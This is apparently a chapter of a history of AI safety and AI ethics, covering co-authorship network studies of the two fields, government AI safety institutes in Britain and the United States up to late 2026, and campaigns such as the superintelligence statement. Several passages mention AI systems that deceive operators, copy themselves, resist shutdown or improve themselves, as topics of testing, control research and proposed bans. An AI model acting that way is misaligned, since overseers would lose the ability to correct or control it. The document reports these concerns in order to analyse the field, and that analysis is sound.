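Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They measured homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. In a hypothetical network of 12 links, six join two safety researchers, four join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Ten of the 12 links stay within a group, so overall homophily is 83 per cent. Homophily is 75 per cent for safety researchers, because six of their eight links are with each other, and 67 per cent for ethics researchers, because four of their six links are with each other.

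The figures for the real network were 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. The overall figure can be higher than both group figures because a link between the groups counts once in the total but counts against each group. The invented network has the same pattern, and the three published figures fit this explanation to one decimal place.

### The mixed authors

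The arithmetic works only if every author belongs to one of two groups, but 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled them. They can't have excluded mixed authors, because homophily would then have been 100 per cent. Under their rule, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. They must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, perhaps according to which list supplied more of their keywords. So their claim that over four-fifths of collaborations join people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" can't be right.

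The measure is also partly circular. When two people write a paper together, both get its keywords, which makes their labels more similar. Two people who wrote all their papers together will have the same label whatever they wrote about. To check their result, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random among the authors and found that the real network was significantly more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also removes the similarity that co-authorship creates, so the real network would have been more divided even if researchers ignored field when choosing co-authors.

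On the other hand, the 51 per cent figure exaggerates how many people work in both fields. A single stray keyword is enough to classify someone as mixed, and the two keyword lists overlap in meaning. For example, "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword. "Testing" and "validation" are also safety keywords, so a paper on testing the hiring program for "gender bias" could count as mixed, though few safety researchers would consider it safety research. Somebody would have to read a sample of the mixed authors' papers to find out how many work in both fields.

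### How much depends on a few people

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors were on 88.1 per cent of these chains, and the top 1 per cent were on 58 per cent. The abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields to 5 per cent of papers, but the results table shows that the figure concerns authors.

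The figures were still 86.4 and 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration doesn't depend on the safety and ethics labels. In any network where a few people have many co-authors, those people will connect almost everybody else.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors from the network. Homophily rose from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent without the top 100, and to 90.7 per cent without the top 400, who made up nearly a tenth of the network. Without the top 100, the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent fell to zero. Roytburg and Miller took this as a sign of fragility, but the share also fell to zero in the shuffled network.

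Their figures on distance are better evidence of a split. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5 per cent they would expect if labels didn't matter. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected within five steps, at 15 per cent. By seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

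The two literatures looked even less separate in a second network, which linked papers that shared an author. Only 46.5 per cent of the links involving safety papers led to other safety papers. The rest led to ethics papers, so a fair number of people must have written both kinds.

### What the conferences miss

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They thought preprints might not represent a research community well, and that many would appear twice, once online and once at a conference. This choice is sensible for most of computer science, but it excludes a lot of AI safety research. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. That research came from AI companies, specialist non-profits and a British government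 institute, and none of it had gone through formal peer review. Roytburg and Miller's sample also lacks posts on Less Wrong.

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found 2,182 on safety. Only 28 of these were about AI systems that scheme, ways of controlling such systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. These are among the topics the field discusses most in public.

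The missing safety researchers are probably the ones furthest from AI ethics. A count of conference papers would hardly include the people who told David Krueger that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Adding them would likely make the fields look further apart. The ethics sample also has gaps, since it omits books, law reviews and other journals, but it at least includes two of that field's own conferences, FAccT and AIES.

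The measured size of the safety field also depends on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller included general work on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs. Silva and Oduro put most of that work in a separate class and defined safety more narrowly, as AI companies do in their safety frameworks. By this narrower definition, safety rose from 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, just passing ethics at 6 per cent.

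They also found that the two fields shared conferences but used different methods. The general machine-learning and language conferences published 97 per cent of the safety papers and about two-thirds of the ethics papers. The table shows how many papers in each field used each kind of method or evidence.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
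| A model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

One group of papers shows that the words used to describe a problem can determine which literature it belongs to. Researchers have found that some methods for aligning language models or making them less toxic harm speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety measures, but the papers present them as ethics problems. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Silva and Oduro had told their model to classify most work on social bias as ethics, so some of the separation they report results from that instruction. However, they recorded vocabulary independently of those labels, which makes the finding about racial harm more convincing.

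### Shared and separate problems

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what safety and ethics papers were about. They first released the study in March 2026, and a later version covers 3,555 papers. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES since both conferences began in 2018. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an older collection, for a total of 1,780.

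This safety sample is much closer to what the field reads than one drawn only from conferences. But sorting ethics papers by venue counts Ryan Carey's work on machines that refuse correction as ethics, because he presented it at the first AIES. It also leaves out fairness papers at NeurIPS, even though most ethics papers appear at general conferences like that one.

One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risk categories. Only the ethics collection had much on management by algorithm at work, people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, or the collection of data without consent. Nearly all the papers on outsiders tampering with an agent's rewards, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer were in the safety collection. Ethics researchers often involved the people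 affected in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields studied:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain;
- badly specified requirements;
- unreliable benchmarks;
- weak governance;
- poor information about training data;
- changes between training data and real data;
- malicious use.

Safety and ethics researchers usually asked different questions about the same problem. If a hiring program was trained on applicants in one city and used in another, a safety researcher would probably ask how many more mistakes it made, while an ethics researcher would ask whether it was still fair to women. Similarly, safety papers tended to treat explanations of a system's decisions as a way to prevent failures, and ethics papers as a way to hold somebody responsible for them.

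The language of the two collections has grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the ethics average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools, which would be a less encouraging explanation than convergence.

The same two researchers had argued in an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), that safety was never mainly about extinction. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and they also followed up references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 results and kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, meaning errors and oddities in data, and the least common was "undesirable behaviour", which included papers on agents that rewrite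 their own code and the few on existential risk.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded from their review that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. The review shows that many researchers work on making AI safe without any interest in superintelligence. But it searched for terms like "robust", which find papers whether or not their authors would call themselves AI safety researchers. The review also left out online forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge are central for parts of the field.

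All these counts involve some boundary-work of their own. *AI Safety for Everyone* defines the field broadly, in the stated hope of bringing more people into it, while *Whose Safety?* defines it narrowly to criticise the definition that companies use. Both papers state these purposes openly, but neither can settle what belongs in the field.

### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers can deal with each other's field. They had a language model read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores determined which of the four ways the paper represented. They excluded 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get.

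| Mode | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Not engaging with the other field's concerns | 3,373 |
| Coexistence | Acknowledging the other field but keeping to a separate agenda | 72 |
| Bridging | Setting out disagreements and looking for joint work | 59 |
| Confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 32 |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a "deliberate refusal to engage", but the scores don't measure intent. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and most papers don't mention most other subjects. Someone who writes about a new way to measure fairness in hiring may simply have no opinion on superintelligence.

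Fewer than one paper in a hundred was confrontational, meaning that it tried to discredit the other side, so the hostility of 2023 appeared mostly in interviews, open letters and opinion pieces. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were more common in safety papers. This fits the earlier proposals for cooperation, nearly all of which came from people concerned with catastrophic risk.

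Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some use in every mode. Confrontation can expose who gets to decide what counts as serious research, and disengagement lets people do technical work without endangering their funding. Coexistence helps groups present a united front to regulators, though problems that fall between them may get no attention. They prefer bridging, but only for particular problems, such as working out how a model reaches its answers. They don't argue that the communities should merge or agree on moral philosophy, and they accept that separate lines of research can be valuable. They also concede that confrontation may be better where compromise would amount to safetywashing.

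### What publication data can show about causes

Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", because the fields' topics overlap so much. They suggest that disputes such as the one over distraction lie behind the split, but they don't test this. Co-authorship also has more ordinary causes, since people write papers with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues. A sociologist who interviews rejected applicants and an engineer who studies the inside of a neural network may never meet, and their work is so different that they would struggle to write a paper together.

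Differences in training can't be the whole explanation, though. Most ethics papers also use automated metrics, and most appear at the same conferences as safety papers, so many researchers in the two fields have similar skills. A better test would compare people who use the same methods. Bo and colleagues divided the researchers they surveyed into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative areas instead of two camps, and someone could apply these labels to the co-authorship network. If technical fairness researchers still rarely wrote with technical safety researchers, training would be a much weaker explanation.

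Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, so it is unclear whether 83 per cent is unusually high. They also combined six years of papers into one network, so their results can't show whether the quarrel of 2023 drove people apart. Separate figures for each year might show this.

Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. The timing does little to show whether the technology or the campaigns caused this increase, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the statements on extinction in the spring of 2023, both at about the right time to explain it.

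The largest gap in the evidence is that it covers only work that got published. Suppose two funders each pay for one project that joins safety and ethics. The first received 20 such proposals and rejected 19, though it accepts a fifth of its other applications. The second received only one. Their published records would look identical, but the first funder's reviewers may well be an obstacle to such work, while the second funder receives few proposals for it.

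Records of rejected grants would let researchers distinguish these cases. Open Philanthropy's account of the 2015 safety grants is an example of how useful such records can be. In it, Open Philanthropy disclosed that one adviser had saved proposals that would otherwise probably have failed. For papers, the machine-learning conference ICLR already publishes its reviews of rejected submissions. A researcher could use them to check whether reviewers are harder on work that combines the two fields, and what reasons they give.

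Even these records would leave out projects that were never proposed. If a student drops a joint project on a supervisor's advice, or a company researcher drops one because they expect the legal department to object, there is no rejection to count. Interviews would be the best way to find these cases.

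## 2023 to 2026: governments adopt, widen and rename AI safety

While researchers on AI safety and AI ethics mostly published separately, governments began putting both groups' concerns into the same documents. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

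The signatories acknowledged that people already used AI in housing, employment and justice, and that fairness, privacy and bias needed attention. But their plan for further work covered only "frontier AI", which they defined as general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the time, along with narrower systems that could do similar harm. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The term "alignment", which MIRI had used in its technical agenda nine years earlier, now appeared in a diplomatic text that China supported.

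Defining frontier AI by how advanced a system is leaves out a lot of harm. A hiring program can reject women unfairly without being advanced, so the definition would normally exclude it, however many firms used it. A chatbot that screened applicants just as badly could be covered, because it might run on one of the newest models. The definition also made a few companies indispensable, since only they had the models that governments wanted to study.

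On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed with ten AI companies to work together on testing new models. The UK government (2023) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies. China had supported the declaration but wasn't part of this smaller group.

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced that April with an initial £100 million. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. Safety research didn't get the whole £100 million, because the taskforce had other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services. Even so, the sum was over ten times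 Musk's 2015 gift.

The institute's main job was evaluation, which means measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Its first tests would cover four subjects:

- **misuse:** whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make chemical or biological weapons;
- **effects on society:** bias, discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- **safeguards:** how easily an attacker could get around a model's restrictions;
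- **loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene.

Ministers had practical reasons to pay for this kind of research. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require secret knowledge that only governments have. Companies did most existing testing themselves, and outsiders couldn't verify their results. Evaluation also suited a country with no law on frontier AI. The institute wasn't a regulator and wouldn't declare systems safe or decide whether companies could release them, so companies could cooperate without giving up control of their products.

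Testing also made the subject more respectable. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised to move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" towards the scientific and empirical. This boundary-work excluded the style of argument that had started the field but kept one of its main questions. Donelan also quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked at Bletchley and later introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, as saying that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. In 2009, the AAAI panel had associated the idea of an intelligence explosion with science-fiction writers.

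The AI Safety Institute soon attracted established researchers. It says David Krueger, who had warned Less Wrong users about how academics saw them, spent six months helping to set it up. In an early account of its methods, the institute reported having two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Several of these bodies use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations.

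### The British and American mandates

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI policy in the White House, thought the two countries meant different things by safety. In an interview for Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), she said that Britain had narrowed the subject to technical problems with future systems, while American policy included young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

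The table compares what the institutes were supposed to do. The British entries come from the founding document. The American ones come from the institute's statement of purpose, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, and from Albergotti's description of its mandate.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
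| Purpose | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI | Help people understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, among other dangers |
| Social harms | Bias, discrimination, manipulation and privacy | Privacy, among other concerns |
| Work | Not among the first testing priorities | Workforce skills |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | By agreement with companies |

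The British and American institutes' written mandates were closer than Nelson suggested. British ministers defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating physical, psychological, social and economic harms from AI, which is very close to the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended. The British institute was narrower mainly because it concentrated on advanced AI, and the American institute did too.

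The difference was clearer in what politicians emphasised. Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the summit, asked whether explicit deepfake photographs weren't "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with them. She used the language of extinction risk to argue for attention to present harms.

### Two meanings of a safe model

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes AI safety as a boundary object and compares its meaning in two American documents. The White House made "safe and effective systems" the first principle of its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and recommended limits on how systems use data, independent audits and protection against harms such as discrimination. California's SB 1047, a bill legislators debated in 2024, mainly aimed to prevent powerful models from causing mass casualties or huge financial losses.

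The hiring program would fail the blueprint's standard, but SB 1047 wouldn't apply to it. Conversely, a model could treat every job applicant fairly and still help a terrorist make a weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so Californian companies never had to meet its definition.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe AI had combined these meanings, covering civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity. A civil-rights lawyer and a pandemic expert could both support it. Wang thinks this flexibility can also hide disagreements. For example, the United States limits exports of advanced chips to China mostly to compete with it, but officials can also present the limits as safety measures and so avoid asking whether the rivalry itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

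Some people who worried about extinction wanted a narrower term. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans should have different names. He guessed that bias researchers were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop it. Nelson replied that research on safe algorithms had always been broad and that others were trying to narrow it.

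Albergotti's history fits the earlier evidence better than Nelson's does. For most of the previous decade, a small group concerned with catastrophe had used the term, and people who studied bias had thought they worked in separate fields. But Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his guess about motives. The people worried about extinction had also done much of the broadening themselves. In 2015 and 2016 they redescribed their problem in terms of vacuum cleaners and office robots to recruit machine-learning researchers.

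Albergotti, who favours a narrow definition of AI safety, compares a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety inspectorate that also has to retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti also reports that someone who attended a March 2024 meeting of the White House's AI advisers worried that conservatives might treat all of AI safety as "woke AI" if it came to include content moderation.

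### How far has "safety" widened?

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), a paper from the University of York, uses an idea from psychology to describe the change. The psychologist Nick Haslam found that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder acts ("vertical creep", in Haslam's terms) and new kinds of behaviour, such as online abuse between adults ("horizontal creep").

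Fearnley and Habli start from the usual definition in safety science, which calls a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Compared with this, "AI safety" has crept vertically to include anxiety and unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and horizontally to include existential risk and discrimination, for which they give the example of biased hiring systems.

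Including existential risk is odd, since human extinction would be a harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli answer that people who study existential risk also worry about humanity losing its autonomy and its ability to create value, which engineers haven't traditionally treated as safety matters. The choice of starting point matters more. AI safety has expanded towards both extinction and bias relative to engineering, but the field itself began with extinction and has since expanded mainly towards present harms.

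Technology seems to explain only part of the agenda's expansion. Fearnley and Habli call the expansion a "direct consequence" of advances in AI, but they later describe the scope of safety as political and as a tool in struggles over resources. Chatbots do explain the new interest in emotional harm, but discrimination by software was a problem long before them. Politicians also had their own reasons to use a broad word. After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A broad text is easier for 28 countries to support.

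They don't decide whether the expansion is good. A broad definition encourages people to look for harms they would otherwise miss and makes them specify which harm they mean. But it can also make "safety" so vague that nobody can tell whether a system is safe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are much more positive about a broad definition, and they give examples of researchers using a narrower one. Some use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, cites the danger that powerful AI poses to civilisation as its reason for existing.

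Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main argument against the narrow definition of AI safety is that catastrophic and ordinary harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Two researchers might run identical experiments on such a model, but under the narrow definition only the one who connected the results to future catastrophes would count as a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want companies to stop separating ethics and safety teams, and funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe.

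Someone worried about extinction could object that this would take money away from the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't. This reply is consistent, but it depends on a comparison that nobody knows how to make well. Effective altruists had the same difficulty when they tried to estimate how tractable superhuman AI was.

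### The safety engineers' objection

Engineers had studied safety for decades before AI researchers adopted the word, and some complain that AI researchers didn't adopt enough of the methods of safety engineering along with it. Fearnley and Habli cite Roel Dobbe, who wants AI developers to apply the lessons of safety science throughout a system's life, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who want AI safety to become part of safety science.

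An engineer assesses the hazards of a particular system in a particular setting, and someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The engineer sets out the reasons and evidence in a safety case, a type of document the British nuclear industry developed more than sixty years ago.

The new institutes often tested a model before anyone knew where people would use it. The same model might be safe for drafting letters and dangerous for choosing drug doses, so a test of its abilities can't show that it is safe. Research on how to stop a model deceiving people likewise does little to show whether a hospital has enough staff to check the model's advice. Raji and Dobbe had made a similar point about Uber, whose managers rarely checked on their drivers.

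Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a field restricted to engineering methods would exclude useful work, such as proposals for licensing models and philosophical research on why a machine might seek power. They also argue that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of a system that pursues goals autonomously. Nuclear engineers could work from well-understood physical processes and clear limits, and an engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate of how often a new model will deceive its users.

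The engineers are right that safety depends on the setting, but, as the reply points out, their methods need information that AI researchers don't have. Some AI researchers have begun to accept the engineers' point and to work on their own safety cases, whose strength depends on the evidence in them.

### Britain drops "safety" from the name

On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports the official explanation that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute also gained a team to work on criminal misuse of AI. Earlier that week, at a summit in Paris, Britain had refused to sign an international agreement on inclusive and ethical AI.

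Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would shift its focus from bias and free speech to cybersecurity and crime. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, critics cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

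The official mission also changed, though neither version contains the word "safety" or "security". On its *About us* page, the AI Safety Institute described its mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity". The AI Security Institute's mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

The institute's later work fits parts of both the old and new descriptions. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of closed models with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such estimates can help a minister judge how long the country has to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack.

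But the institute also published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject it had listed in 2023 under both misuse and effects on society. So it kept some social research, especially where it also mattered for security, but officials dropped bias from the institute's focus altogether.

Months after changing its name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants to researchers outside government for work on keeping advanced AI under control. This is good evidence that the government had not abandoned the older safety agenda. The grants also matter to academics who want to study alignment and have depended on funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

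Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who support the institute, warn that it could overstretch its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. They would rather it helped private firms learn to test AI and developed ways to verify what AI agents do. Their concern about scarce staff is fair, but private firms have more reason to pay for product testing than for basic research on alignment.

Politics explains the institute's new name better than technology does, because the models available in mid-February 2025 were much the same as those available a few weeks earlier. The name helped mark bias as outside the institute's focus, while work on hacking and control continued and probably grew.

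### America drops "safety" too

President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration disliked much of the previous administration's AI policy and later attacked effective altruism. *Wired* reported in March that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to research partners. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

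The two camps had argued for years over who could claim the word "safety", and now officials had removed both camps' terms. The attendee had feared something similar in 2024, when conservatives were already criticising "woke AI". The change also made it harder for university researchers to justify work on fairness to NIST, whatever systems they studied.

Testing continued under the new name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 were still running, and that officials had renegotiated their terms to fit the new administration's directives. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes plans to evaluate their models before release and to do related research.

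The centre's funding appears to have grown too. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) puts it at $55 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the largest so far, and counts 17 assignments under the administration's AI Action Plan. Cummings writes for a website about grants, so an official budget would be better evidence. The money pays for the centre's own operations, unlike Britain's fund, which supports outside alignment researchers.

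On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to new models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts.

The centre was becoming less independent and less open. Later that month, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff were informally reporting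 to a White House office.

By then the agency, which sets technical standards, had yet another name. In 2026 the American government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Singularity Institute had given up a similarly futuristic name in 2013, partly because researchers felt awkward about it.

The end of publication may have affected research more than any of the new names. Company researchers might still learn from the centre's tests of their own models, but other scientists can't check its methods or build on its findings. Outsiders also can't tell how much work on loss of control continues there. In Britain, by contrast, they can use published studies to compare the institute's work before and after its renaming.

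### Britain's institute in late 2026

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In September Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and also security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

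The institute had gained influence in government, but it still had no legal right to access AI models. That month the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. The 2023 decision to concentrate on frontier models had left the institute dependent on companies, and therefore on the US government, because most of those companies are American.

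Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to change this. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the MPs praised the institute's research but identified ten gaps in the law. Britain had no power to demand access to models or to stop a company deploying a dangerous one, and companies had no duty to report serious incidents. The MPs also wanted the government to define which harms and risks are acceptable. This is close to what safety engineers had been asking for, and testing alone can't settle it.

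At the end of November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main warnings. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

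This possibility had led MIRI's researchers to mathematical logic. The directors' reasons were different, because they could point to companies that already used AI to build their next models. The technology itself therefore explains much of their concern. But the earlier alliance with government was needed to create an official body whose staff tested these models and could take the results to the prime minister. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on principles for controlling AI at their 2027 summit in Britain.

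## 2025 and 2026: new political allies and distance from effective altruism

The new government institutes worked mostly with the companies whose models they tested, while campaigners looked for allies outside the industry. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference and the 2023 pause letter, turned to clergy, trade unions, actors, and populist politicians on the left and the right.

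### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, the institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

More than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities signed the open letter at the start, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The total later passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026)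 also lists Prince Harry; a papal adviser on AI; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and two conservative media figures, Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, the latter a former strategist in Trump's first White House.

The signatories didn't all agree about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions are fair, because a ban that ends once developers can proceed safely is also a safety rule. Whether someone thinks of it as a rule or a ban probably depends on whether they expect developers to manage that in five years or never.

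The 2025 statement's demand for public consent was a change, because it would give ordinary people something like a veto. In 2009 the AAAI panel had wanted experts to reassure the public, and in 2023 the pause letter had asked companies and outside experts to write the safety rules.

The institute released a poll on the same day. Only 5 per cent of Americans supported the current, unregulated development of AI, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who don't support the status quo may want a different change or have no opinion. The relevant figure is 64 per cent, which is still a clear majority.

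### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A single sentence couldn't keep such a varied group united for long, so the institute helped the group write a longer text. Hardin (2026) announced it in New Orleans on 4 March 2026, in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, on behalf of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations. The text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), contains 33 principles under five headings.

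Seven of the principles concern keeping humans in charge. They include the ban on superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, and a prohibition on systems that improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. MIRI's researchers had worked on self-improvement and shutdown as mathematical problems when almost nobody else was interested. Trade unionists and evangelicals were now demanding solutions to both problems, although nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system won't resist being switched off.

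The other 26 principles range much more widely. The signatories want to stop monopolies, protect children from emotional manipulation, test chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts before release, and make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. They don't mention discrimination in any of the 33 principles. An applicant rejected by the hiring program might still benefit from the liability principles, but she would have to show that the program's bias was a defect. In a supplement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, does warn of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asks for protection of workers' civil rights. Conservatives had attacked "woke AI" for years, so the drafters may have left discrimination out to keep their support, but the omission alone doesn't prove it.

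The coalition also drew new boundaries. The signatories complain in their preamble that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. Transhumanists had openly hoped to do roughly that, and the first people to worry about superhuman AI had come from their email lists. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a summary of other outlets' reports, the organisers deliberately left out leading industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Musk had paid for most of the institute's first research grants in 2015. The industry wasn't entirely excluded, though, because DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman has signed the declaration.

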